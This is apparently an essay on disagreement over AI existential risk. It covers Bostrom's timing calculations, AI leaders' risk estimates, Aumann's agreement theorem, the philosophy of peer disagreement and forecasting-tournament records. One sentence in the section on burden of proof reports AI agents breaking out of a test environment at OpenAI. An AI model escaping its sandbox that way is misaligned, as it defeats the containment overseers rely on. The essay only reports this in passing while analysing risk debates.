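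Delay also does harm, because people keep dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates that disease, ageing and accidents kill 170,000 people a day. He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this by 1,360 years, to 1,400. Building it immediately, rather than never, then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1,360/1,400, or 97%. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom's later models allow for risk aversion and for safety research that makes waiting worthwhile, and in many of them it is best to delay by months or a few years.

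All these figures leave out people who haven't been born yet. Someone who counts future generations has much less reason to hurry, because those generations could still benefit from a superintelligence that arrives a century late but won't exist if humanity dies out. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) takes roughly this view. It recommends developing AI slowly enough to reduce the existential risk to a negligible level, for example under 0.001% per century. Bostrom's simplest threshold is almost 100,000 times higher. In a forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he described his focus on existing people as worth investigating as part of a more complex view, but said he wouldn't call it the correct stance.

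In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticizes the paper without disputing its odds. He cares about future generations, and he doubts that many living people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take this gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The break-even rule does not account for consent, since a gamble can be good for people on average even if nobody had the right to take it for them.

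### Sceptics who call a small risk too high

Some of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave low odds but still thought the danger serious. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one who wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". A third objected to the group's label because he considered himself concerned about the risk despite his low estimate.

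This is consistent. The sceptics' final median, a 0.12% chance of extinction, amounts to about 10 million deaths on average, not counting later generations. By the break-even rule, someone who would refuse to build AI at a 1% risk must think the disaster would be at least 99 times as bad as success would be good.

Rosenberg and colleagues don't report how many sceptics felt this way, and a person can call a risk too high without wanting to give up the technology. The 1% in these remarks is also about eight times the group's median estimate. Still, the remarks show that people with a low P(doom) aren't necessarily relaxed about AI. At least one sceptic thought the two groups' disagreement over the odds should make no difference to policy.

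### Builders who expect a large one

The heads of some leading AI companies give high estimates of the risk but are determined to build AI anyway. At a conference in September 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go really well. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) also reports that Elon Musk, who has put his P(doom) as high as 20%, expected AI to turn out well. But he had partly reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't, and said he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called himself an optimist but said the underlying risk was "pretty high".

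If Amodei were choosing between building AI and a world in which nobody builds it, a 25% risk of disaster would be acceptable only if he thought the disaster would be less than three times as bad as success would be good. Few people who expected the disaster to kill everyone would think that. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people who run AI companies may have an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, judging by their public appearances and careers. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes a model in which risks of a few per cent can be rational for humanity as a whole, but someone who cares only about his own survival should accept even larger ones.

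But no single company faces that choice. Suppose a company's leaders think the risk will be 26% if they stop and leave the field to less careful rivals, and 25% if they continue. Even extremely risk-averse leaders could then decide to build. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic, as saying that people there understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". Growiec and Prettner also mention competitive pressure as an explanation. Musk's wish to see what happens sounds more like an appetite for risk, though one remark is weak evidence of his temperament.

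Amodei has since become less willing to give a number. He said in an interview that a fixed percentage makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. He thinks the risk is very low if the industry and governments choose well, but could be higher than the usual estimates if they don't. So for him the main decision is how to build AI, not whether to. According to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, he wrote that not developing AI would deprive humanity of its benefits but that "building it too fast is reckless", and both Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed his call for a slower pace. Altman added that pacing doesn't mean stopping, according to The New Indian Express' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*.

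Companies' appetite for risk would be easier to distinguish from their fear of rivals if they published the highest risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's safety policy at 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The policy refers to "acceptable" risk and "severe harm" without defining either. The reviewers point out that the company will operate with some tolerance whether or not it states one.

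### Who has to prove what

The break-even rule requires an estimate of the chance of disaster, and many people don't trust any of the available estimates. Someone who can't narrow the chance down further than 0.12% to 20% can't tell whether it is above or below a break-even point of 1% or 10%. Her decision may then depend on whether she thinks developers must show that AI is safe before they build it or critics must show that it is dangerous before anyone stops them.

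People who place the burden of proof on developers often accuse the other side of confusing a cautious forecast with a cautious decision. It may be cautious to predict that AI will change little, but not to stake humanity's future on that prediction. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference in 2001 with a toll bridge. A cautious planner would assume half the expected number of drivers when estimating revenue, but ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks, when designing the bridge. By this reasoning, a researcher who sees a 10% chance of human extinction shouldn't wait for overwhelming evidence before supporting a change of course.

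The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration typically weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments for AI risk, but they would have taken real demonstrations of dangerous abilities seriously. Such a sceptic can answer that engineers know trucks exist and how much they weigh, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. If an untested argument were enough to shift the burden of proof, anyone with a frightening enough story could halt almost any technology. The usual reply is that the first clear demonstration might be the catastrophe itself. That reply is strong only if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller failures first, so this part of the dispute depends on a forecast rather than on values.

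Bostrom has a different objection to making developers prove safety first. He argues that doing nothing isn't safe either, and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. A surgeon who had to prove that the operation was safe would never operate, and the patient would die of the disease. The comparison fits people who are already old or ill better than it fits humanity as a whole, which isn't dying.

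Amodei's position in January 2026 depended on who would bear the costs of precautions. In a passage Lockwood quotes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that a credible risk was enough to justify significant costs to himself and Anthropic. But regulation also imposes costs on others, and he worried that badly written rules would waste their time without making anyone safer. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. He cited a sharp acceleration in AI progress and AI agents that had broken out of a test environment at OpenAI, so his view of the facts seems to have changed more than his values did.

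### How much of the dispute this explains

Differences in values can't explain why experts state such different probabilities. Someone unusually afraid of extinction has no reason to think it more likely. She might exaggerate her estimate to get people to act, but the final medians in the adversarial collaboration differ by a factor of more than 160. It is hard to believe that two groups with the same private estimates would end up that far apart after eight weeks of explaining their reasoning to each other. Koçak and colleagues also found that only about a ninth of the root conflicts in podcast arguments about existential risk came from value judgements.

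Values probably explain more of the disagreement about what to do. About half of the researchers in AI Impacts' newer survey put the risk between 1% and 25%, and many plausible break-even lines fall in the same range. Two of these researchers could easily agree on 5% and want opposite policies. Values can matter even when the estimate is very low. A 0.01% risk, about the highest figure anyone attributes to LeCun, is still ten times the example limit in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. But the 99.99% that Axios reports for Yampolskiy is above the limit even in Bostrom's simplest calculation.

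But a small difference in the odds can also lead people with the same values to favor opposite policies. In Jones's model with a coefficient of 1, doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best choice from using the AI for 40 years to not using it at all. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to ask each expert how likely a catastrophe is and what chance of one she would accept. The large surveys have concentrated on the first question.

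## What experts should conclude from the fact that they disagree

Suppose two AI researchers, Clara and Nora, have read the same papers and argued about them for weeks, and each considers the other clever and honest. Clara puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and Nora puts it at 20%. These were the median estimates of the sceptics and the concerned participants at the end of the adversarial collaboration. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether Clara and Nora can both reasonably keep their estimates.

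### Aumann's theorem

The best-known argument that experts can't rationally agree to disagree is a theorem. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their credences in an event are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. Their credences are common knowledge if both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. If two experts tell each other their estimates face to face and trust each other, the estimates become common knowledge.

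To prove this, suppose the sisters share a prior, and what is common knowledge between them leaves 10,000 equally likely ways the world could be. We can sort these worlds into piles according to what Clara might have learned. Whatever she learned, it left her estimate at 0.12%, so 0.12% of the worlds in every pile end in catastrophe, which makes 12 worlds in total. If we sort the same worlds by what Nora might have learned, 20% of each pile ends in catastrophe, which makes 2,000. The same 10,000 worlds can't contain both 12 catastrophes and 2,000, so two people who share a prior can't be in this position.

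Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. In Aumann's example, the world is in one of four equally likely states, and an event happens in states 1 and 4. Rosa learns only whether the state is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. Sam learns only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, Rosa's credence is 1/2 and Sam's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Sam doesn't know that Rosa knows his credence, because he can't rule out state 3, where she couldn't tell whether it was 1/3 or 1.

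Rosa and Sam come to agree if they tell each other their credences. Once Sam says "a third", both know that state 4 is ruled out. Rosa then says "a half" again. In state 3 she would have said zero, so Sam rules out state 3 and moves to a half too, without ever hearing what she saw.

Real people don't fully meet these assumptions, but *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews later work in which similar results hold under weaker ones. For example, people don't have to be certain that they have understood each other, because a small doubt about that justifies only a small difference in credence. The paper also cites a calculation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which shows that two ideal reasoners with a common prior have less than a 10% chance of still differing by more than 10% after exchanging about a thousand bits, whatever the topic. A computer uses roughly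 that many bits to store one sentence. By comparison, the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on the project.

Ideal reasoners also can't predict which way they will disagree next. If Nora can tell today that Clara's next estimate will again be lower than hers, Clara isn't making full use of what Nora has told her. Yet most people who followed the adversarial collaboration could have correctly predicted that the sceptics' next estimates would again be lower than the other side's.

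If Clara and Nora share a prior and reason well, they should talk until they reach the same estimate, which needn't lie between 0.12% and 20%. Both sisters might finish at 30% if their separate pieces of evidence are more alarming together than either is alone.

### Different priors and where they come from

Aumann's result doesn't apply if the sisters have different priors. He admitted that it might count as evidence against common priors, since people who respect each other do disagree, though he added that they may suspect each other of systematic bias. Morris (1995) asks why economists allow people different tastes but rarely different probabilities, when the standard theory derives both separately for each person. If priors are as personal as tastes, neither Clara nor Nora has to change hers.

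Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, replies that a prior has a history, and that people have beliefs about that history. He asks each person to imagine the time before nature had given anyone a prior. Her beliefs at that imaginary time, including beliefs about how people come by their priors, are her pre-prior. She is "pre-rational" if her actual prior is what her pre-prior implies once she learns who got which prior:

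q(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E)

Here q is her pre-prior, p₁ is her own prior, p₂ is the other person's and E is any event.

Hanson's example is a gene for optimism or pessimism, which fits the temperament theory. Suppose such a gene made Clara cheerful and Nora gloomy, and it alone explains why Clara starts at 0.12% and Nora at 20%. Each sister was equally likely to inherit either version, and which one she got had nothing to do with AI. Nora should therefore think a catastrophe would be just as likely if the sisters' versions had been swapped. But then she would have started at 0.12%. To be pre-rational, she would have to regard 0.12% as the right figure in that case and 20% as the right figure in this one, which contradicts the judgment that a catastrophe is equally likely in both.

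So if Nora thinks, "Had I been born cheerful, I would hold Clara's view", she can't rationally keep favouring her own prior unless she believes she was more likely to inherit gloom if AI was going to be dangerous. Clara is in the same position. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson compares this to learning that someone put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior. You would probably want to change it back.

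Nora, however, has nothing to change hers back to. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses a similar objection by Wei Dai. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will expect coins to land heads two thirds of the time or one third. Even if the robot knows about the flip, it can keep its expectation without breaking any law of probability, and Hanson's condition includes no method for finding a better one. Hanson replied in the discussion that he was proposing one constraint on rational belief and that a complete recipe was too much to ask.

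He allows that a prior might depend on the average temperament of the species. That would suggest Clara and Nora should both move towards what a person of average cheerfulness would think. But one commenter on the post saw no reason to expect the species average to be better than anyone's own prior, and humans as a species could easily be too cheerful or too gloomy about AI.

The argument also applies only to differences that come from chance. A superforecaster might say that years of scored forecasts had corrected her bad habits, and an alignment researcher might say that his expectations came from working with AI. Hanson would count what they learned as information they could pool, not as part of their priors. How much Clara and Nora should change their views therefore depends on how much of the gap between them comes from temperament, which nobody has measured in AI experts.

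### Whether the disagreement is honest

In practice, few people defend their opinions by appealing to an unusual prior. They usually think they have reasoned better than the other person. Cowen and Hanson suspect that this belief, which most people hold without much evidence, causes most lasting disagreements. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field.

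Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest when people break the standards of reasoning they apply to others, even if nobody is lying. People object when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest, or a school administrator picks his own son for a prize, even if both sincerely believe they are being fair. Clara might similarly attribute Nora's 20% to nerves and her own 0.12% to the evidence. If she would reject the same explanation from Nora with the roles reversed, her disagreement is dishonest in this sense.

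Cowen and Hanson also argue that people who avoid this fault must be very rare. If one in ten thousand of the world's two million academics avoided it, and each academic had a thousand long conversations, about ten pairs of such people should have found each other and stopped disagreeing on topics where self-flattery matters. Cowen and Hanson knew of no such pairs, except possibly among fans and cult members, whose agreement has an easier explanation.

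Much of this case depends on casual observation, and they concede that some of their "facts" about disagreement may be wrong. They also concede that a high opinion of oneself can be useful. A scientist who is unreasonably hopeful about her project may work harder on it, and AI research might well learn more from people like Clara and Nora than from two people who had settled on 10%. The field may therefore have a reason to want stubborn researchers, but their usefulness gives Clara no reason to think her number is right.

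Cowen and Hanson suggest that someone in Clara's position could look for signs of self-deception, such as strong emotion or an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments, and disagree only with people who show more of them than she does. But they recognise that a self-deceived person will notice whichever signs favour her, and they end by recommending only that people be more wary of their own judgement.

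### Splitting the difference or holding firm

Philosophers have mostly approached the question through simpler cases, in which two people, called epistemic peers, have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines splitting a restaurant bill evenly with four friends. He works out in his head that each person owes $43, and one friend gets $45. The two have been right equally often when they disagreed in the past, and neither is tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks he should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

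Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, which says you should give the opinion of someone whose judgement you consider as good as yours the same weight as your own. In his example, you think horse A won a race, and such a friend thinks horse B did. If you could reasonably be 70% sure that you were right just because the opinion was yours, then after a hundred such disagreements you would expect to have been right about seventy times. You would conclude that you were the better judge, even though you never learned who won any of the races. Elga considers this absurd, so he thinks you should be only 50% sure in each case.

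If the sisters are peers, both should therefore move a long way. They would end up at about 10% if they split the difference by averaging their credences, but at 1.7% if they averaged their odds. Elga himself says that equal weight doesn't in general mean averaging.

He also allows people to stand firm against a plainly absurd answer. If you calculate your share of a modest dinner as $28 and your friend calculates it as $280, you can be fairly sure that she made the mistake. This wouldn't help Clara, even if Nora's 20% strikes her as ridiculous, because her own 0.12% may strike Nora as equally ridiculous. Elga thinks the exception doesn't apply when both people react in the same way and neither person's reaction has been more reliable in the past.

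Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20% in some claim. You read it correctly, but your peer misreads it and arrives at 80%. On the equal weight view you should both move to 50%, even though only one of you made a mistake. The view can also make a belief reasonable when both people have misread the evidence. If the evidence supports 30%, but one person carelessly arrives at 70% and another at 90%, the view entitles both to a credence of 80% once they compare notes.

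Kelly still thinks other people's opinions count. In one of his examples, a mathematician finds a correct proof, and one colleague after another independently tells her it is flawed. Kelly thinks she should become less sure of it, even though she is right. In his view, a person has to weigh the original evidence together with other people's judgments of it, and those judgments count for more as the number of independent judges grows.

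On Kelly's view, whichever of Clara and Nora read the evidence better should change her view less, but each thinks she did. Christensen points out that a diner could always tell himself, "If $43 is correct, I have no need to revise", even if seventeen expert calculators had all got $45. Kelly would agree that the diner should defer to the seventeen. When only two people disagree, though, Kelly's view may correctly describe which of them is being reasonable without giving either a way to find out.

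Many good philosophers reject the equal weight view, which by its own standard means that its defenders should be less confident in it. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen said that this disagreement had made him significantly less confident in the view, but that he was probably still "a bit more confident" than it allows.

### Whether AI experts are peers

The equal weight view seems to require people to give up nearly all their controversial opinions about politics or philosophy. *Disagreement* (2012) sets out this sceptical argument under the subtitle "A Good Peer Is Hard to Find". Elga thinks peers are so hard to find in such disputes that the argument rarely applies.

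His example is two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Each thinks the other was wrong about most of these questions. So even if one friend sets aside her views on abortion, she will think the other is less likely than she is to be right about it. A multiplication problem is different because you can judge someone's arithmetic without taking a side on the disputed answer.

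The dispute about AI catastrophe is more like a dispute about abortion than one about arithmetic, because the sceptics and the concerned participants also disagreed about timing, base rates and long theoretical arguments. Some of them plainly didn't regard the other side as peers, since most of the sceptics wouldn't have become less worried if leading alignment researchers had.

But the two groups agreed about more than Elga's friends do. They made similar forecasts about much of the near future and about what AI will be able to do by 2100. They could also judge each other on grounds outside the dispute, since most of the sceptics were superforecasters and the concerned participants generally knew more about AI. It isn't clear which qualification matters more for a forecast about 2100, so each side has a reason to take the other seriously.

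Elga's reasoning can also make it too easy to dismiss criticism. If Nora sets aside only the question of catastrophe when she judges Clara's reliability, she will trust Clara less because she thinks Clara is wrong about timing and base rates. She might even grow more confident when Clara disagrees, as Elga accepts she should if Clara has been wrong often enough about related matters. If Nora also sets aside those related questions, Clara looks like a peer again. The sisters are arguing about those questions too, so Nora can't fairly use her own answers to them to disqualify Clara.

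The opinion of someone who falls short of being a peer still deserves some weight. Christensen notes that disagreeing with even a slightly less accurate friend should make you less sure of your share of the bill. How much this affects the sisters depends heavily on how they combine their numbers.

| Weight given to the other sister | Clara, simple average | Clara, odds | Nora, simple average | Nora, odds |
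|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 18% | 13% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.7% | 10% | 1.7% |

If Clara thinks there is a 10% chance that Nora's way of reasoning is right, a simple weighted average is appropriate, and it raises her estimate about seventeenfold, to 2.1%. To stay below 0.2%, she would have to give Nora's way of reasoning less than about a 0.4% chance of being right. That is a lot of confidence that Nora is wrong, given that Clara considers her sister clever and honest. If Nora gave Clara's way of reasoning the same 10% chance, her own estimate would hardly change.

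### Whether the evidence allows more than one credence

Both sisters could keep their numbers if the same evidence can justify different credences, a view philosophers call permissivism. Its opponents defend uniqueness, the thesis that a body of evidence supports exactly one credence in a given claim.

The philosopher Roger White made the best-known case for uniqueness in 2005. He imagined a trial in which the evidence allows a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. White asked why she should then bother to weigh the evidence. She could take a pill that gave her one of the two beliefs at random, and either one would be reasonable. That is plainly no way to reach a verdict, so he concluded that the evidence can't allow both beliefs.

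Miriam Schoenfield, who defends permissivism, answers that people can reasonably have different standards for weighing evidence. One person may trust simple theories more, and another theories that fit every detail. A juror who thinks her own standards usually lead to the truth has a good reason to prefer them to a pill that would give her the right belief half the time. Another juror with different standards can say the same about his.

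Christensen describes a case in which permissivism is hard to accept. Two doctors examine a gravely ill patient and find that only two diagnoses fit. One doctor gives 65% to the simpler diagnosis, and the other gives 65% to the one that fits the data slightly better. The treatment for the simpler diagnosis is excruciating. If the first doctor is a permissivist, he may have to say that his colleague's odds are just as reasonable as his own, but that he is ordering the excruciating treatment anyway. Nora would be in a similar position if she asked governments to halt a technology that might cure diseases, and so would Clara if she asked the public to live with the risk.

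Even if permissivism is true, it may not justify both sisters' credences. Christensen points out that even if the evidence allows a range of credences, a gap as wide as the sisters' suggests that at least one of them is outside it. Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, raises a further problem for people near the edge of the range. If Clara doesn't know exactly where the range ends, a credence slightly closer to the middle is safer than hers, because it is reasonable whenever hers is and may be reasonable even if hers isn't.

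Uniqueness has its own difficulty with exact numbers. If 0.12% were the one correct response to the evidence, anyone who said 0.13% would be making a mistake, and Kelly finds this too extreme to believe. Christensen mentions a possible reply, that meagre evidence supports a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If that is true of the evidence about AI, both sisters are being too precise.

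### Gaining truth and avoiding error

People might weigh evidence differently partly because some people mind being wrong more than others do. William James made this point in his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*, answering the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James replied that gaining truths and avoiding errors are separate goals. Someone who cared only about avoiding errors would believe nothing, and James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever because they might get hurt. He thought people have to balance the two goals according to their temperament, because evidence can't determine the right balance.

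Richard Pettigrew has given James's idea a mathematical form. For outright belief it is simple. If a true belief is worth R, a false one costs W and suspending judgement is worth nothing, then a person with credence c in a claim should believe it when c × R is greater than (1 − c) × W, which means that

c > W / (R + W)

Nora is 80% confident that AI won't cause a catastrophe. If she considers a false belief three times as bad as a true one is good, her threshold for belief is 75%, and she can believe that there will be no catastrophe. If she considers it nine times as bad, the threshold is 90% and she should suspend judgement. So two people who both put the risk at 20% might reasonably talk about it very differently.

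Pettigrew explains different credences by looking at how inaccurate each one could turn out to be. A common penalty for inaccuracy is the squared distance between the credence and the truth, which is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. A credence of 20% has a penalty of 0.64 if the catastrophe happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, while 50% has a penalty of 0.25 either way. Before seeing any evidence, someone who wants to limit the worst case should therefore choose 50%. A bolder person might give a weight λ to the best case and 1 − λ to the worst. If λ is more than a half, her weighted penalty is smallest when her credence is λ or 1 − λ. A weight of 80% leads to a prior of 20% or 80%, and 99.88% leads to 0.12% or 99.88%.

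On this view, temperament could give the sisters different priors without making either of them irrational. Clara would be more willing to risk a large error. But fear of error, unlike fear of disaster, pushes people towards 50%, and boldness can't explain why Clara chose 0.12% rather than 99.88%. The prior also depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Someone who wants to limit their largest possible error, but who distinguishes ten futures of which only one is catastrophic, would start with a 10% probability of catastrophe.

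Hanson's argument about genes has less force here because an appetite for risk is a value, not a belief. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* remarks that two people who discover that their beliefs differ only because of genetic chance seem to have a reason to average them, but that averaging their values seems less reasonable.

The example of doctors is a better objection. When a doctor risks being wrong, the patient bears the consequences, and the same is true of experts who advise governments about AI: other people suffer if they are wrong. James also allowed such risks only in momentous choices that evidence can't settle and a person can't avoid. Governments may be unable to avoid deciding what to do about AI, but Clara and Nora can avoid choosing an exact number by giving a range.

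### When the cause of a belief is a reason to doubt it

Suppose a psychologist now convinces Nora that her estimate is 20% because she has an anxious temperament. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen described a similar discovery about himself. He went to Oxford as a graduate student in 1961, when he could have gone to Harvard. Most philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most who studied at Harvard rejected it. Cohen thought he had good arguments for the distinction, but he was disturbed to think that he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

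Concluding that the distinction is false would be an example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. For example, a child who learns from a dishonest uncle that seven times eight is 56 has still learned something true.

Katia Vavova argues that a discovery like Cohen's should change a person's mind only if it gives her good independent reason to think she is mistaken. Scored forecasts could give Nora such a reason. Suppose, using invented figures, that when anxious people give a danger a 20% chance, it happens 5% of the time. Nora would then know to lower her forecast, and roughly by how much. If dangers that cheerful people give a 0.12% chance happen 1% of the time, Clara should raise hers. A commenter on *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* sensibly adds that someone who has already corrected her forecasts based on her record shouldn't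 correct them again when she learns about her genes.

Without such a record, Nora knows only that her estimate would have been different if she had been more cheerful. That tells her little, since it would also have been different if somebody had hypnotised her. Christensen points out that everyone knows a peer could disagree with them, but an actual disagreement makes it more likely that they have made a mistake. Nora already has that evidence from Clara. She learns from the psychologist that she can't dismiss Clara's estimate as mere cheerfulness while treating her own as the product of reading.

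Schoenfield connects the question to permissivism, the view that the same evidence can allow more than one credence. If the evidence does allow several and temperament only affected which of them Nora holds, she can keep hers. She has more reason to worry if the evidence allows only one, because an irrelevant cause may have led her away from it.

Vavova's principle has the troubling consequence that Nora needn't revise her beliefs about risk if anxiety might have affected all of them, including how she reads her own track record. She would have nothing independent left to check them against, and so no good independent reason to think she is mistaken. Vavova's defenders can say that someone who doubts everything can't tell which way to revise. A critic can answer that people would then never have to correct their most thorough biases.

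### Acting without agreement

Two experts may never agree on a number, but one of them might have to decide whether to act on her own estimate alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study groups in which any member can go ahead with a project that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each misjudges the project's value by a random amount. Members who agreed about the value would not have this problem, so Bostrom and his colleagues consider Aumann's theorem as a solution. They doubt that it helps much in practice, partly because real people have different priors.

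Bostrom and colleagues model a harmful project whose value is −1, which people estimate with a typical error of 1. Someone deciding alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. If four people could each go ahead independently, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, because the most optimistic person determines the outcome. They therefore recommend that people in this situation hold back more than their own estimates suggest.

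If Clara could release an AI system that twenty equally careful colleagues had each declined to release, she should suspect that she has underestimated the danger. Likewise, if Nora alone could block a project that all the others thought worth the risk, she should suspect that she has overestimated it. Such self-doubt protects them only against errors that people make independently, not against errors they pick up from one another.

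## How forecasts of AI have fared and whether evidence has moved the experts

Clara and Nora each need an independent reason to think the other is the worse judge, and the obvious place to look is a record of past forecasts. Nobody can score an estimate for 2100 yet, but in 2022 the participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also answered shorter-range questions, and the first of those can now be scored.

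### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the answers. The questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI.

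| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now trust the experts more about AI's abilities. The surprises on all four tests probably had the same cause, which is that AI improved faster than people expected, so together they count for little more than one surprise. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65, would therefore exaggerate the evidence.

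On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. In these examples, specialists expected more change in their own field than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

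Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These methods were hard to beat because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change works well for nuclear attacks but badly for AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, since individual errors partly cancel out. But the median couldn't correct for underestimating AI, because nearly everyone made that error.

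### Accuracy and views on the long run

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This matters more to the dispute about catastrophe than the Olympiad result does. Many people take the superforecasters' low estimates seriously because superforecasters have a good record. But the participants' record in this case doesn't favour either the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI or the experts' higher one, so neither Clara nor Nora can cite it to show that people who share her view are better judges. A policymaker would have had some reason to prefer the lower estimate if the most accurate participants had also been the least worried, or the higher one if they had been the most worried.

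Skill could still be related to P(doom) despite this finding, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and P(doom) were −0.3, and luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in people's scores. The observed correlation would then be only about −0.15, and a study of 169 people would fail to detect it about half the time. The scores also combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and bioweapons, and someone could forecast one of these subjects well and another badly.

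The experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks are some evidence in their favour, but mostly on a question that the two sides don't dispute. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics and the concerned participants made similar forecasts of what AI will be able to do by 2100, but disagreed about how soon it would take over from humans and what would happen to people then.

### Older records

Earlier studies of experts were also discouraging. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped to organise the tournament, collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades and published the results in 2005. On average, the experts did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts who explained events through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive,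 some of them decades old. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and the experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts.

Tetlock's finding that reasoning from a big idea usually produces worse forecasts seems to support the sceptics, who distrust long theoretical arguments and prefer base rates. But AI has not fitted this pattern well. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly because top forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. He suggests that starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly, which usually works better, may work worse for AI than reasoning from the big idea that AI improves predictably as developers use more computing power and data.

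Some of the experts he consulted don't think the misses need explaining. AI's abilities tend to rise together, so the failed forecasts from 2022 to 2026 may amount to one large miss, and even a good forecaster will sometimes miss. The record so far fits both this view and the view that something does need explaining. The next few years could help decide between them, since misses due to a single piece of bad luck shouldn't keep recurring in the same direction.

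### Nine months of shared evidence

If evidence were bringing forecasters together, their answers to the same question should get closer over time. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the LEAP panel answered a question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Members used a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

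The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part in both 2025 and 2026. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, so the gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25. In 2025 the superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level, but in 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century", as the experts did.

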